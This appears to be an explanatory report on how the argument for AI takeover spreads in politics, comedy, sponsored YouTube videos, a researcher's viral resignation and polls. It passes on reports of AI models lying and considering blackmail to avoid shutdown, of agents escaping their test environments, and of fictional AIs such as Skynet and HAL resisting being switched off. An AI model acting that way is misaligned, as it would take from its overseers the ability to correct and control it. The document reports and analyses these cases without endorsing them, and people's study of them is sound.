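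Six months later, Tegmark and Sanders told the April panel's audience that 95% of Americans opposed an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. Hanna asked on the podcast, "What polling?" The figure probably includes everyone in the institute's poll except the 5%. If so, it counts as opponents people who weren't sure and people who only wanted slower or better-regulated development. The 64% is a fairer measure of support for the statement's demand, though it still comes from a campaign group with an interest in the answer.

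The institute has been involved repeatedly in Sanders's campaign. Tegmark spoke at both his panel and his briefing. Sanders's data centre bill cites the institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and the 2025 statement, according to the forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*. In September 2026 the institute organised the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Sanders and Bannon both spoke. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that the institute had issued 33 principles for the movement in March, including that humans must remain in charge of AI.

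Left and right did not arrive at the same demand entirely independently. Tegmark has joked with his wife about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", and his institute did much to assemble it. But the institute could only bring together people who were willing to join, and according to Axios, Sanders and Bannon had also found common cause against data centres.

### Sanders and Bannon compared

| | Bernie Sanders | Steve Bannon |
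|---|---|---|
| Culprit | Billionaires racing for wealth and power | Silicon Valley oligarchs with transhumanist aims |
| Victim | Workers, and ultimately the human race | Young workers, and human beings as they now are |
| Mechanism | Companies build systems that they don't understand and can't control | Companies replace people and make the rest dependent on them |
| Remedy | A permanent ban, a pause, a federal department and a treaty | A prohibition until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |

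Sanders and Bannon both denounced the technology oligarchs at the assembly, as Democracy Now!'s *Bernie Sanders y Steve Bannon encabezan una “Asamblea Pro-Humanos”* (2026) reports. But they disagree about what drives those oligarchs. Sanders thinks it is greed, so taxing the companies or taking half of their shares would help. Bannon thinks it is partly a belief that humanity should be superseded, so a new owner with the same belief would be no improvement.

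Politicians and campaigners on both left and right complain that AI is regulated less than everyday businesses. Casar says it is less regulated than a food truck, Tegmark makes the comparison with sandwiches, and Bannon has told his listeners that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill takes more paperwork. The comparison appeals to the left because it makes companies look privileged, and to the right because it makes officials seem to be bothering the wrong people.

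Left and right would find it harder to keep agreeing once someone had to enforce a ban. Sanders wants a cabinet department with the power to approve models before their release and to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Bannon promised the "deconstruction of the administrative state" in 2017, and a lasting ban would probably require him to rebuild some of it. China is another problem, because a ban in one country might only move the work elsewhere. Sanders cites Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev as a model, whereas Bannon has long been a hawk on China. Still, a deal has some support on the right. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, wants Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement, although Roll Call reports that he did not endorse Sanders's ban and called for a "more measured approach".

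Neither Sanders nor Bannon explains much about how an AI would gain power. Sanders leaves that to guests such as Tegmark and to his bill, which forbids abilities including deceiving people and subverting shutdown commands. These abilities match step 4 of the takeover argument fairly well. Bannon explains how companies would gain power, and his account would apply equally if every AI were perfectly obedient.

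Voters can reasonably support a ban without knowing how an AI might take over, much as people can oppose a chemical plant next door without knowing any chemistry. That knowledge matters more when a government offers them something short of a ban. Voters whom Sanders or Bannon persuaded mainly to distrust the companies might be satisfied with higher taxes on them, new owners or better protection for workers, even though none of these would make a superintelligence easier to switch off.

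## What happens to the argument when comedians, video makers and talk-show hosts retell it?

Comedians, video makers and talk-show hosts mostly keep the beginning and end of the argument. They tell their audiences that AI is becoming extremely capable and that people may lose control of it, but they rarely explain why a machine with a harmless goal would try to gain power. They replace that explanation with something more familiar, such as untrustworthy billionaires, lost jobs or a film.

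Four segments about AI reached quite different audiences. The comedian Jon Stewart covered AI on *The Daily Show* in April 2024. Hank Green, an author and YouTube star, presented "We've Lost Control of AI" on the science channel SciShow in late 2025. The comedian Bill Maher gave a monologue about AI on his HBO programme in April 2026, and the Fox News host Will Cain discussed it on his show in November 2026.

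| Step of the argument | Green | Maher | Stewart | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes more capable than people | Kept | Kept | Only at work | Kept, as AI that improves itself |
| Training doesn't reliably give AI the intended goals | Partly: nobody knows how AI works | Replaced: AI has no conscience | Absent | Absent |
| Power and survival help with most goals | Absent | An example, but no reason | Absent | Absent |
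| A capable AI may resist correction | Partly: people have lost control | Kept | Absent | Partly: people may lose control |
| The loss of control may be permanent | Softened to "catastrophe" | Kept, as extinction | Absent | Unclear |

Green's column relies on critics' accounts and Cain's on a short programme description, so both men may have said more.

### Hank Green and the missing word

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns about the risk of extinction from AI, sponsored Green's episode. The episode got 1.8 million views, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 investigation by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

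Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, attacked the episode in *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI* and listed the claims he disputed. They include a medal-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a comparison with the Manhattan Project, and an essay in which Dario Amodei says that people don't understand how AI works. So Green covered the growth of AI's abilities and part of the problem with training. But a system that people don't understand isn't necessarily dangerous, and Brown's list includes no claim about why an AI system would resist correction.

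The episode's title also presented a prediction as something that had already happened. People had not lost control of AI in late 2025, and the International AI Safety Report concluded in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet cause such a loss of control.

The best-known complaint about the episode is that Green was too mild. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (fromjason.xyz, 2025) accuses him of reading out the 2023 statement on extinction "almost verbatim" while leaving out the word "extinction". In the essayist's rough notes on the video, also on fromjason.xyz, Green says the signatories warn that "addressing the risk of AI" should be a global priority, and he starts quoting only at "should be". If the notes are right, he left out the risk the signatories had named while paraphrasing the first half of the sentence, not while quoting it. The essayist adds that the word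 was also missing from the video's description, which makes a slip of the tongue unlikely.

The change makes Green's claim much easier to defend. Someone who worries only about unemployment or fake videos can agree that the world should address the risk of AI, and Green doesn't have to show that AI could kill everyone. But the change is misleading about what the experts signed. Green relied on their authority, introducing them as Nobel Prize winners, scientists and heads of AI companies. A viewer could reasonably conclude that they had endorsed a general call for caution, when they had signed something far more alarming and more disputed.

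The essayist suggests that Green wanted to spare his viewers or was embarrassed. Another possible explanation is that he doubts the claim. He later told The Philadelphia Inquirer, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'". He might not have wanted to say "extinction" in his own voice, though he could have quoted the statement in full and then disagreed with it. ControlAI doesn't seem to forbid the word. The word appeared three times on ControlAI's web page, and *RA x ControlAI video what if AI just keeps getting smarter*, a script it developed with another channel, Rational Animations, presents future AI as a significant extinction risk.

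Brown's essay also contains mistakes. He says that the 2023 statement isn't the one that several Nobel laureates signed, and treats the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which never mentions extinction, as the "original document". The call came out two years after the statement. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both signed the 2023 statement and won Nobel Prizes in 2024, so Green was right to use the plural. Brown is right that many more laureates signed the Red Lines call, which warns of disinformation, mass unemployment and engineered pandemics. He considers the extinction theory "unsupported nonsense" and wishes Green had cited the call instead. The call would have fit Green's doubts better, but it would not have represented his sponsor's views well.

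### Bill Maher's psychopaths

Maher was much less restrained. Anthropic had just announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos, to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it would give the model to only about 40 companies to help them fix their systems. Maher later wrote that he had considered delivering his 17 April monologue "without any jokes", which he had never done in 23 years (LateNighter, 2026).

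He kept more of the argument than the other three did. He described the industry's plan as building a superintelligence that "can outthink us" and then seeing what happens, "like getting the cat high". According to *P(doom)* (2026), an anonymous blog's summary of the segment, he also dismissed the idea that people could simply unplug AI, saying that models already lie and use blackmail to protect their own existence. He said outright that the result could be extinction.

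But Maher explained the danger mainly by the character of AI and the people who make it. "AI programs are geniuses, but they're also psychopaths," he said in the version quoted in TheWrap's *Bill Maher Slams Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Other Tech Leaders*. He added that they choose nuclear weapons in war games far more often than humans do, because they can only calculate and have no conscience. The comparison to psychopaths is closer to the original argument than a robot that hates people would be, since psychopaths are often indifferent to their victims. However, it still suggests that the danger comes from a defective personality, while the original argument applies even to a system with a harmless goal and no personality.

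Maher called the industry's leaders "sociopaths" and "practically robots themselves", and treated autism as an insult. He said five men ran the world and couldn't read a social cue between them. LateNighter counts Hinton among the five, although he doesn't run an AI company and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger.

Yet Maher also used these men as his main evidence. He quoted Altman, Hinton and Musk to show that the people making AI are scared of it, and argued that it is therefore time to "shut the whole thing down" until somebody understands what is going on. Mocking their judgement and then relying on it is a little odd, though a manufacturer's fear of his own product does deserve more weight than his praise.

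The numbers also became simpler. According to the *P(doom)* summary, Maher gave Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction as 10% to 20%. He then spoke of "a 20% chance of extinction" and compared it to Donald Trump's odds of beating Hillary Clinton in 2016. The comparison illustrates well that unlikely things happen, but Maher had dropped the lower end of the range and stated Hinton's guess as fact.

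Maher's case for a shutdown also depends on AI not being worth much. According to InsideHook's *Bill Maher on AI*, he complained that it hadn't cured cancer but could write emails and make obscene cartoons, and he accused people of "selling your humanity for bar tricks". In Why Evolution Is True's *Bill Maher’s new rule* (2026), a generally sympathetic blogger thought he gave AI "overly short shrift" and ignored the productive things it can do. We would lose little by pausing AI if it could only do bar tricks, but Maher had begun with a more capable model, one that could find dangerous flaws in other companies' software.

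By June, Bill Maher had moved on to talking about graduates who fear that AI will take their jobs, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Bill Maher’s New Rule* (2026).

### Jon Stewart and the jobs

Stewart had focused on jobs from the start. In April 2024 he played clips of executives who promised that AI would cure diseases and fix the climate, then a clip of Mark Zuckerberg showing how it could help make toast. His main point was that every technological advance had promised a life without drudgery, but "the reality is they come for our jobs". According to TheWrap's *Jon Stewart Explains the AI ‘Bait and Switch’*, he also showed six presidents, from George H.W. Bush to Joe Biden, promising that displaced workers could simply retrain.

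None of this requires an AI that seeks power or escapes control. Stewart's AI does what its owners want, which is to let them employ fewer people. The segment makes a different argument from the takeover argument, so it would be unfair to criticise it for leaving out that argument's steps. I include it because it shows what a well-known comedian thought most worth saying about AI two years before Maher's monologue. The clip got a million views in less than half a day, according to iMore's *Watch the viral AI clip*, perhaps helped by Stewart's complaint that Apple, which had made his previous show, wouldn't let him cover the subject.

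Two months later, a journalist added talk of a takeover to Stewart's remarks about job losses. Stewart had told a podcast that "we are aiding and abetting in our own destruction", referring to workers whose output trains the software that replaces them. He guessed that unreleased products could replace 70% of the labour force. Berger (2024), in *Jon Stewart rings the alarm on AI*, introduced these remarks with the phrases "human-aided robot takeover" and "AI invasion". Anyone who read only the headline and the opening could easily have counted Stewart among the people who fear extinction.

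Stewart did move closer to them in October 2026, when he interviewed the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon and called what he heard "more sobering than I imagined" (Previty, 2026, *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'*). Even then, Stewart himself went after a familiar target when he mocked Trump's voluntary safety accord with the AI companies (International Business Times UK, 2026, *Jon Stewart Mocks Trump Strategy on AI Self-Regulation*), and the warning about extreme risks came from Coxon.

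### Will Cain, Skynet and the Matrix

Cain's programme of 23 November 2026 began from a warning by executives at Meta and Anthropic that humanity could soon lose control of AI that improves itself. Cain believes "we're willingly sleepwalking into *The Matrix*", according to Fox News Radio's *The Man Building Our AI Future Just Said Something Terrifying* (2026). He and two guests also discussed a viral "lizard person" clip, the 2028 Democratic field and Jennifer Lopez.

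The description keeps rapid self-improvement and loss of control but leaves out goals and power. Cain added the word "willingly". The executives warn about AI that people can't control, whereas sleepwalkers get into trouble without anyone forcing them. That is closer to people voluntarily handing over control, and *The Matrix* shows where it might end. In the film, machines run a simulated world, and most people inside live ordinary lives without noticing that they depend on it completely.

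The plot is a misleading guide to handover, though, because the humans in *The Matrix* lost a war and the machines put them in the simulation. The character who best fits Cain's description is Cypher, a rebel who knows the truth and bargains to return to the simulation because he misses eating good steak.

Four days earlier, Cain had also used *The Terminator*, in an episode with "Skynet Is Here" in its title. Skynet is the military AI in those films that becomes self-aware, fights its operators' attempt to shut it down, and sets out to exterminate humanity. The comparison instantly conveys that an AI might resist being switched off, which is step 4 of the argument and the one many newcomers find hardest to believe. Joe Rogan mentioned both films to Sam Morril in a single sentence.

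Comparing the AI to Skynet also implies that it is hostile, which the argument doesn't need. The ControlAI script compares superintelligence to people who have nothing against ants but build over a colony because they want the land. A summary attached to *RA x ControlAI video what if AI just keeps getting smarter* says that the AI would be indifferent rather than malevolent. A listener who is thinking of Skynet may reasonably object that nobody would program a computer to hate people, and believe that this refutes the argument.

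*The Terminator* also suggests that an AI must become conscious before it is dangerous. An earlier SciShow episode, *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*, tried to correct this by pointing out that AI in films always takes over once it gains consciousness, while real AI can affect people's lives without it. The *Terminator* films also give human resistance fighters a decent chance of winning, which makes a takeover look less permanent than the argument implies.

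Audiences often make the film comparisons themselves. When the newsletter underthedesknews ran an interview with Nate Soares, readers brought up a Jerry Bruckheimer film, "Starnet" (presumably Skynet) and HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL fits the argument best. It stays polite throughout, but kills the crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it, because it thinks this would harm its mission.

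### Who pays for the videos?

Some of the online warnings are part of a paid campaign, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's investigation gives the fullest account of it. For about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to convince elite institutions that AI might cause human extinction. Now some organisations in the same movement are paying people with large audiences to spread the warning.

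The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since it launched a programme for them in 2025, and it plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. ControlAI pays for individual videos. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they posted was about AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe. The investigation doesn't give a price for any single video, so it doesn't show what Green's channel earned.

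Campaigners can get far more views by paying other video makers than by posting on their own channels. ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration had 1.6 million. Safety advocates have also approached the hosts of Veritasium, a channel with more than 20 million subscribers. But view counts can include repeat views by the same person and views by people who didn't watch to the end.

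Creators generally disclose the sponsor, but they differ in how much they reveal about its role. SciShow says its earlier AI episode was made "in partnership with" the Future of Life Institute, and in *The Ethics of AI*, StarTalk thanks "our friends" there for their support. Rational Animations reveals more, naming ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, as a co-writer of the script and saying that his organisation gave extensive feedback over several rounds. This is much more useful to viewers, because a sponsor who helps write a script has more influence than one who buys a minute in the middle of the video. The fromjason.xyz essay makes the same distinction when it complains that Green's whole video was the advertisement.

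Super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections) backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump have responded by attacking the campaigners' motives. They call the safety community "doomers" who hold back American progress and promote rules that would favour Anthropic. The claim about Anthropic has some basis, since two of the movement's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in the company. But some of these campaigners want an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, which would hurt Anthropic as much as anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denies that the campaigners are trying to help the AI companies, though he thinks many are "too cozy" with them.

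OpenAI's Chris Lehane went further and blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" for a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home. An account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The attack gives speakers a serious reason to be careful about what they seem to encourage, but it doesn't affect whether their warning is true.

The creators say in their defence that they are explaining research the public would otherwise never hear about. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs a research nonprofit, told the fellows in Berkeley that ordinary people don't know the field's jargon and that "no one will understand you". Janet Oganah, who posts about AI and work on TikTok, said that her audience, which is about 70% women and includes many people from the African diaspora, might not otherwise hear from this community. Green said he wanted to expose viewers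 to a variety of views, and pointed to his unsponsored interviews with Soares, Bernie Sanders and critics of AI hype. His own scepticism supports him, since a sponsor looking for a mouthpiece would be unlikely to choose someone who finds its main claim silly. Still, sponsors can change what an audience hears about without changing what any presenter believes, and that was the purpose of the 60% rule.

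The audience may distort the message as much as the funders do. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about the Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid a shutdown. It flopped. Unlike Green, who avoided a more frightening word, Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep inside the research paper. The new title drew more viewers, and the video reached 10 million views.

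### The step they lost most often

The four retellings most often left out step 3, which explains why power and survival would be useful to an AI with almost any goal. Maher gave an example of an AI protecting itself but attributed the behavior to psychopathy, and the accounts of the other three contain nothing similar. Without this step, a takeover seems to require an evil machine, so people who don't believe in evil machines can easily dismiss the argument.

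Specialists also leave out parts of the argument. The video team at 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that takes AI risk very seriously, made a film about superintelligence that passed 10 million views and another that passed 3 million. The team then realised they had been "circling around the central message" and decided to go through the whole argument at least once.

Four famous cases can't show how often this happens. Two are known mainly through other people's descriptions, and Stewart wasn't trying to make the takeover argument. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to randomly sample programmes and videos about AI risk and check each full transcript against the five steps.

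## Why did one resignation in September 2026 reach so many people?

News of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic probably spread so widely because the public had spent the summer hearing about AI agents that escaped from their tests, and because a senior colleague still at the company publicly agreed with him within an hour and a half. Anger about data centres may also have helped, and once the story was big, it drew more coverage because of its size. All of this happened at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

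### From a post on X to the evening news

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On the evening of Tuesday 8 September he published seven posts on X. In the first he announced that he had resigned and said that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the third he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

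According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but not fake. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals. He had worked there for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, so he couldn't profit from making Anthropic's technology sound powerful, though he still had a financial interest in the industry through his equity in OpenAI.

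Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes later, according to the timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which roughly means making it do what people intend. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

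On Wednesday Coxon spoke to Anderson Cooper on CNN and, according to The Daily Wire, to Bret Baier on Fox. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the risk of extinction. Somebody created a Wikipedia article about Coxon the same day, and the singer Sheryl Crow soon urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Forlini heard about it when an arts reporter asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse" in a group chat with other reporters, none of whom cover technology. By Friday the story had reached celebrity news, in TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026).

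Politicians responded just as quickly. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that within about two days Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. On 13 September Dario Amodei said in a CNN interview that he mostly agreed with Coxon. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *I Agree With Jacob* that the two agreed only about the danger. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, whereas Amodei had just written that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

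### Earlier warnings

| Date | Who gave the warning | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, on leaving OpenAI | 6.1 million views |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, on leaving Anthropic | About 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, in an open letter | No view count |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, on leaving Anthropic | 169 million views and 164,000 reposts in five days |

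The view count for Coxon's post is well supported. Geudens (2026), in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'*, embedded the post when X's counter showed 167 million views, and paddo reported 169 million a day later. The older figures need more caution. They come from Lichtenberg's article in Fortune, whose journalists used generative AI for the research, although an editor checked the facts. paddo gives almost the same numbers for Leike and Sharma but also cites Fortune, so those numbers may not be independent. Lichtenberg is the only source for the size of the July letter. Even if Leike's post had twice as many views as reported, Coxon's would still have had nearly 14 times as many.

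Coxon gave a much simpler warning than Leike, Sharma or the July letter, saying that AI could kill everyone and giving a date. Leike complained that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", so Lichtenberg's description of that post as "nearly identical" to Coxon's overstates the likeness. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril", and PC Gamer quoted a joke that the AI safety resignation letter was now "a distinct literary genre". The July letter asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI, a phrase that would not frighten many people. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks fear spreads well because it is the simplest story.

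### Views are not readers or converts

View counts are weak evidence for Lichtenberg's claim that "over 100 million accounts on X" were showing that the subject had become respectable. X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether or not that person reads it, and one person can add several views. Views don't measure agreement either, and the count presumably includes Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of fomenting fear.

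Only about one view in 200 led to a like and one in 1,000 to a repost. Sharma's post drew roughly five times as many reposts per view, perhaps because a larger share of the people who saw it already cared about AI safety. Most people who saw Coxon's first post may have missed his most alarming claim. By 10 September the first post had over 150 million views, but the third, which contained the words "kill us all", had 24.1 million. Many others will have seen that claim in a headline, which X's view count doesn't include.

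### Did Hubinger's reply make the difference?

paddo argues that the reach came from the replies and not the message. Safety researchers had been resigning with similar warnings for two years, and their employers had mostly stayed silent. This time people who still worked there agreed. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also found the responses more shocking than the resignation.

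The view counts offer some support for the idea that Hubinger's reply helped spread Coxon's thread. By 10 September the reply had 40.2 million views, compared with 24.1 million for the post he was endorsing. An hourly record of views from the first evening would be better evidence, because it could show whether the thread began to spread widely before or after Hubinger replied.

The other insiders probably mattered less. Anna Wang of Anthropic posted her agreement about 16 hours after Coxon, when the story was already in the news, so its spread was at least part of the reason she posted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called the episode a preference cascade, in which people keep quiet about a view they share until others voice it, then speak up together. This fits junior staff better than their leaders, since Amodei, Hinton and Musk had already given their own odds of catastrophe.

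Insider support alone can't be enough, because the July letter had plenty of it. Its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, all at least as senior as Hubinger. Hubinger added a number and the phrase "kill all humans".

### A summer of escapes

Coxon explained it as "a question of timing". In an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he pointed to recent cases of AI systems escaping their test environments. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced such escapes about a week apart. Yudkowsky and Soares trace OpenAI's trouble to May, when agents first broke loose inside the company, and say the public learned only in August how much worse it was than the first announcements had implied.

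Lambert compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face and breakthroughs such as OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, dried the ground out. The Navier–Stokes solution is the weaker example because it had little time to change anyone's mind before Coxon resigned. OpenAI published it the same day, 8 September, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

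The escapes are a good explanation for why Coxon's resignation reached more people than Sharma's, which came months before them. They also gave television producers something concrete to show. CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026) begins with the summer's events at OpenAI rather than with Coxon. But the escapes don't explain why the July letter, which employees wrote in response to one of them, had less effect. Coxon's resignation may have had more effect because worse details had come out in August, or because one man quitting his job makes a better story than a letter from 1,100 people.

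### Data centres

Lichtenberg puts more weight on the public's anger about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Data centres were not a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023. In several opinion trackers, Americans moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% told Reuters/Ipsos that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity rates. In other polls, at least 71% opposed having a data centre nearby, a larger share than opposed a nuclear plant nearby. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. Local opposition had already blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year.

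Someone who is angry about an electricity bill may be glad to share a post in which an insider calls AI companies reckless, though his anger gives him no particular reason to believe that AI will kill everyone. The backlash could therefore help a warning spread without making more people believe it.

The timing fits less well than Lichtenberg suggests. Opposition was already high in July, when the employees published their letter, and Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning. The polls are also American, but British politicians and broadcasters took up Coxon's warning just as fast. A researcher could test this explanation by checking whether opponents of data centres were more likely to share the post than people with otherwise similar views on AI.

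### How an availability cascade works

Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, described how a belief can grow through repetition alone. They called the process an availability cascade, and it works roughly like this:

1. Someone makes a striking claim about a risk that most people can't check for themselves.
2. Others repeat it, so examples of the risk come to mind more easily.
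3. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, so the claim seems more plausible.
4. Some people take the number of believers as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet, because they don't want to look ignorant or careless.
5. The claim now seems to have even more support, so more people repeat it.

None of these steps depends on whether the claim is true. People who leave a theatre because everyone else is leaving will go whether or not there is a fire, so the size of the crowd at the exit is poor evidence either way. As Lichtenberg says, Coxon's reach doesn't make his claim more credible than Hinton's or Sharma's. That is hard to reconcile with Lichtenberg's remark, earlier in the same article, that "the wisdom of crowds is speaking loudly", because crowds are wise when their members judge independently, and in a cascade they mostly copy one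 another.

Some of what happened in September looks like a cascade. The view count became part of the news, so the post's popularity was itself a reason to cover it. A week later, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) covered the surge of fear for NPR. But Hubinger and his colleagues knew from their own work what people inside Anthropic believed, and were not just copying others. Their replies were therefore real evidence of those beliefs, though much weaker evidence about whether the beliefs were right.

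Campaigners sometimes start cascades on purpose, and sceptics suspected that they had started this one. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Joe Rogan's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, came out the same day. paddo regards the newspaper story as an ordinary press embargo. Lambert suspects that Coxon asked safety groups for help but thinks nobody expected the post to spread so far. Planning could explain the post's strong start, but many planned campaigns never reach a large audience.

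The cascade explanation is limited because it fits almost any story that becomes big. It also allows for luck, since a small early advantage can decide which post takes off. It may explain how Coxon's audience grew from millions to more than 100 million, but the summer's escapes and Hubinger's reply better explain why his warning was the one that spread.

### How 10% became a safety alarm

Hubinger was describing his own uncertainty about something that has never happened, but many outsiders took it as a technical finding. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that when the head of alignment science says "10%", most non-technical people assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Hinton has conceded much of this about his own odds. He told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making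 a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

The date changed too. Coxon had said that insiders believe AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade (about 2030), while Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, to 2036. Shendruk (2026) merged the two in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, giving a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. TMZ promised to reveal "just how much time we have left". Davila Montenegro (2026) objects in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that naming a precise year doesn't make the evidence more precise.

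The chance of extinction can also motivate work on safety rather than alarm. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) doesn't know how worried he should be. But he calculates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save an expected eight million lives or more, so he agreed to advise a new safety institute. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), security experts concluded that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic.

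### Would you board the plane?

The comparison with flying did the most to make the number alarming. Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing one-in-ten odds of disaster. In late November, the political commentator BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) was still using the comparison in *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*

The plane comparison fits in one important respect. When the possible loss is everyone's life, people don't need to think disaster likely to want the builders to stop. If one flight in ten crashed, a large airport would have dozens of crashes a day, though a ten per cent chance sounds small in a weather forecast. It also matters that the warning comes from the engineers, who know the machine best and have good reason to praise it.

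The comparison fails because the two numbers would rest on different evidence. About 185,000 people have died in civilian aviation accidents, according to *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, and investigators learned from those accidents until the risk on American airlines was close to zero. A safety chief at Boeing who said 10% would have test results and crash records to justify it. Hubinger's number is a judgement about systems that don't exist yet, and the comparison makes it sound as well supported as an aviation statistic. This isn't very reassuring, though, because most people would also refuse to board a new kind of plane if its designers had no idea how often it would crash.

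The comparison also leaves out the benefits. A traveller who stays at home misses a holiday, but a patient who can only be treated overseas might accept a 10% risk. People who expect AI to cure diseases see their own position as closer to the patient's.

Finally, a passenger can refuse to fly, but nobody can opt out of a world with superintelligence, which strengthens the complaint that AI companies are gambling with other people's lives. An airline can also remove the danger by grounding the plane, whereas if Anthropic alone stopped, its competitors could carry on. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic keep going because "they believe no one else will act responsibly".

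## What do polls show about public fear of AI takeover?

Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only about a quarter think extinction is likely, and hardly any of those people rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* reported on 30 September 2026 that 73% of adults were concerned. Less than four months earlier, a poll for the magazine The Argument found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

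These polls are only indirect evidence about fear of a takeover, because their questions are about extinction, survival, harm or human control. Someone who expected machines to rule people forever without killing them could truthfully answer that extinction is unlikely. People could also say that AI threatens human survival because they fear terrorists will use it to make a virus, which would be misuse rather than a takeover.

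### The main American polls

Few surveys of opinion on AI provide comparable results over many years, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* The best record of concern about AI causing human extinction comes from the polling firm YouGov, which has repeated one question since at least April 2023, when it asked more than 20,000 adults (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023).

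Other pollsters took up the subject in the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results of a poll that Public First, a London firm, ran for Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) appeared two days later. YouGov polled for The Economist and published results in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked about the pace of AI and about human control, and Labow (2026) summarises the results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

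| Poll | Date | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
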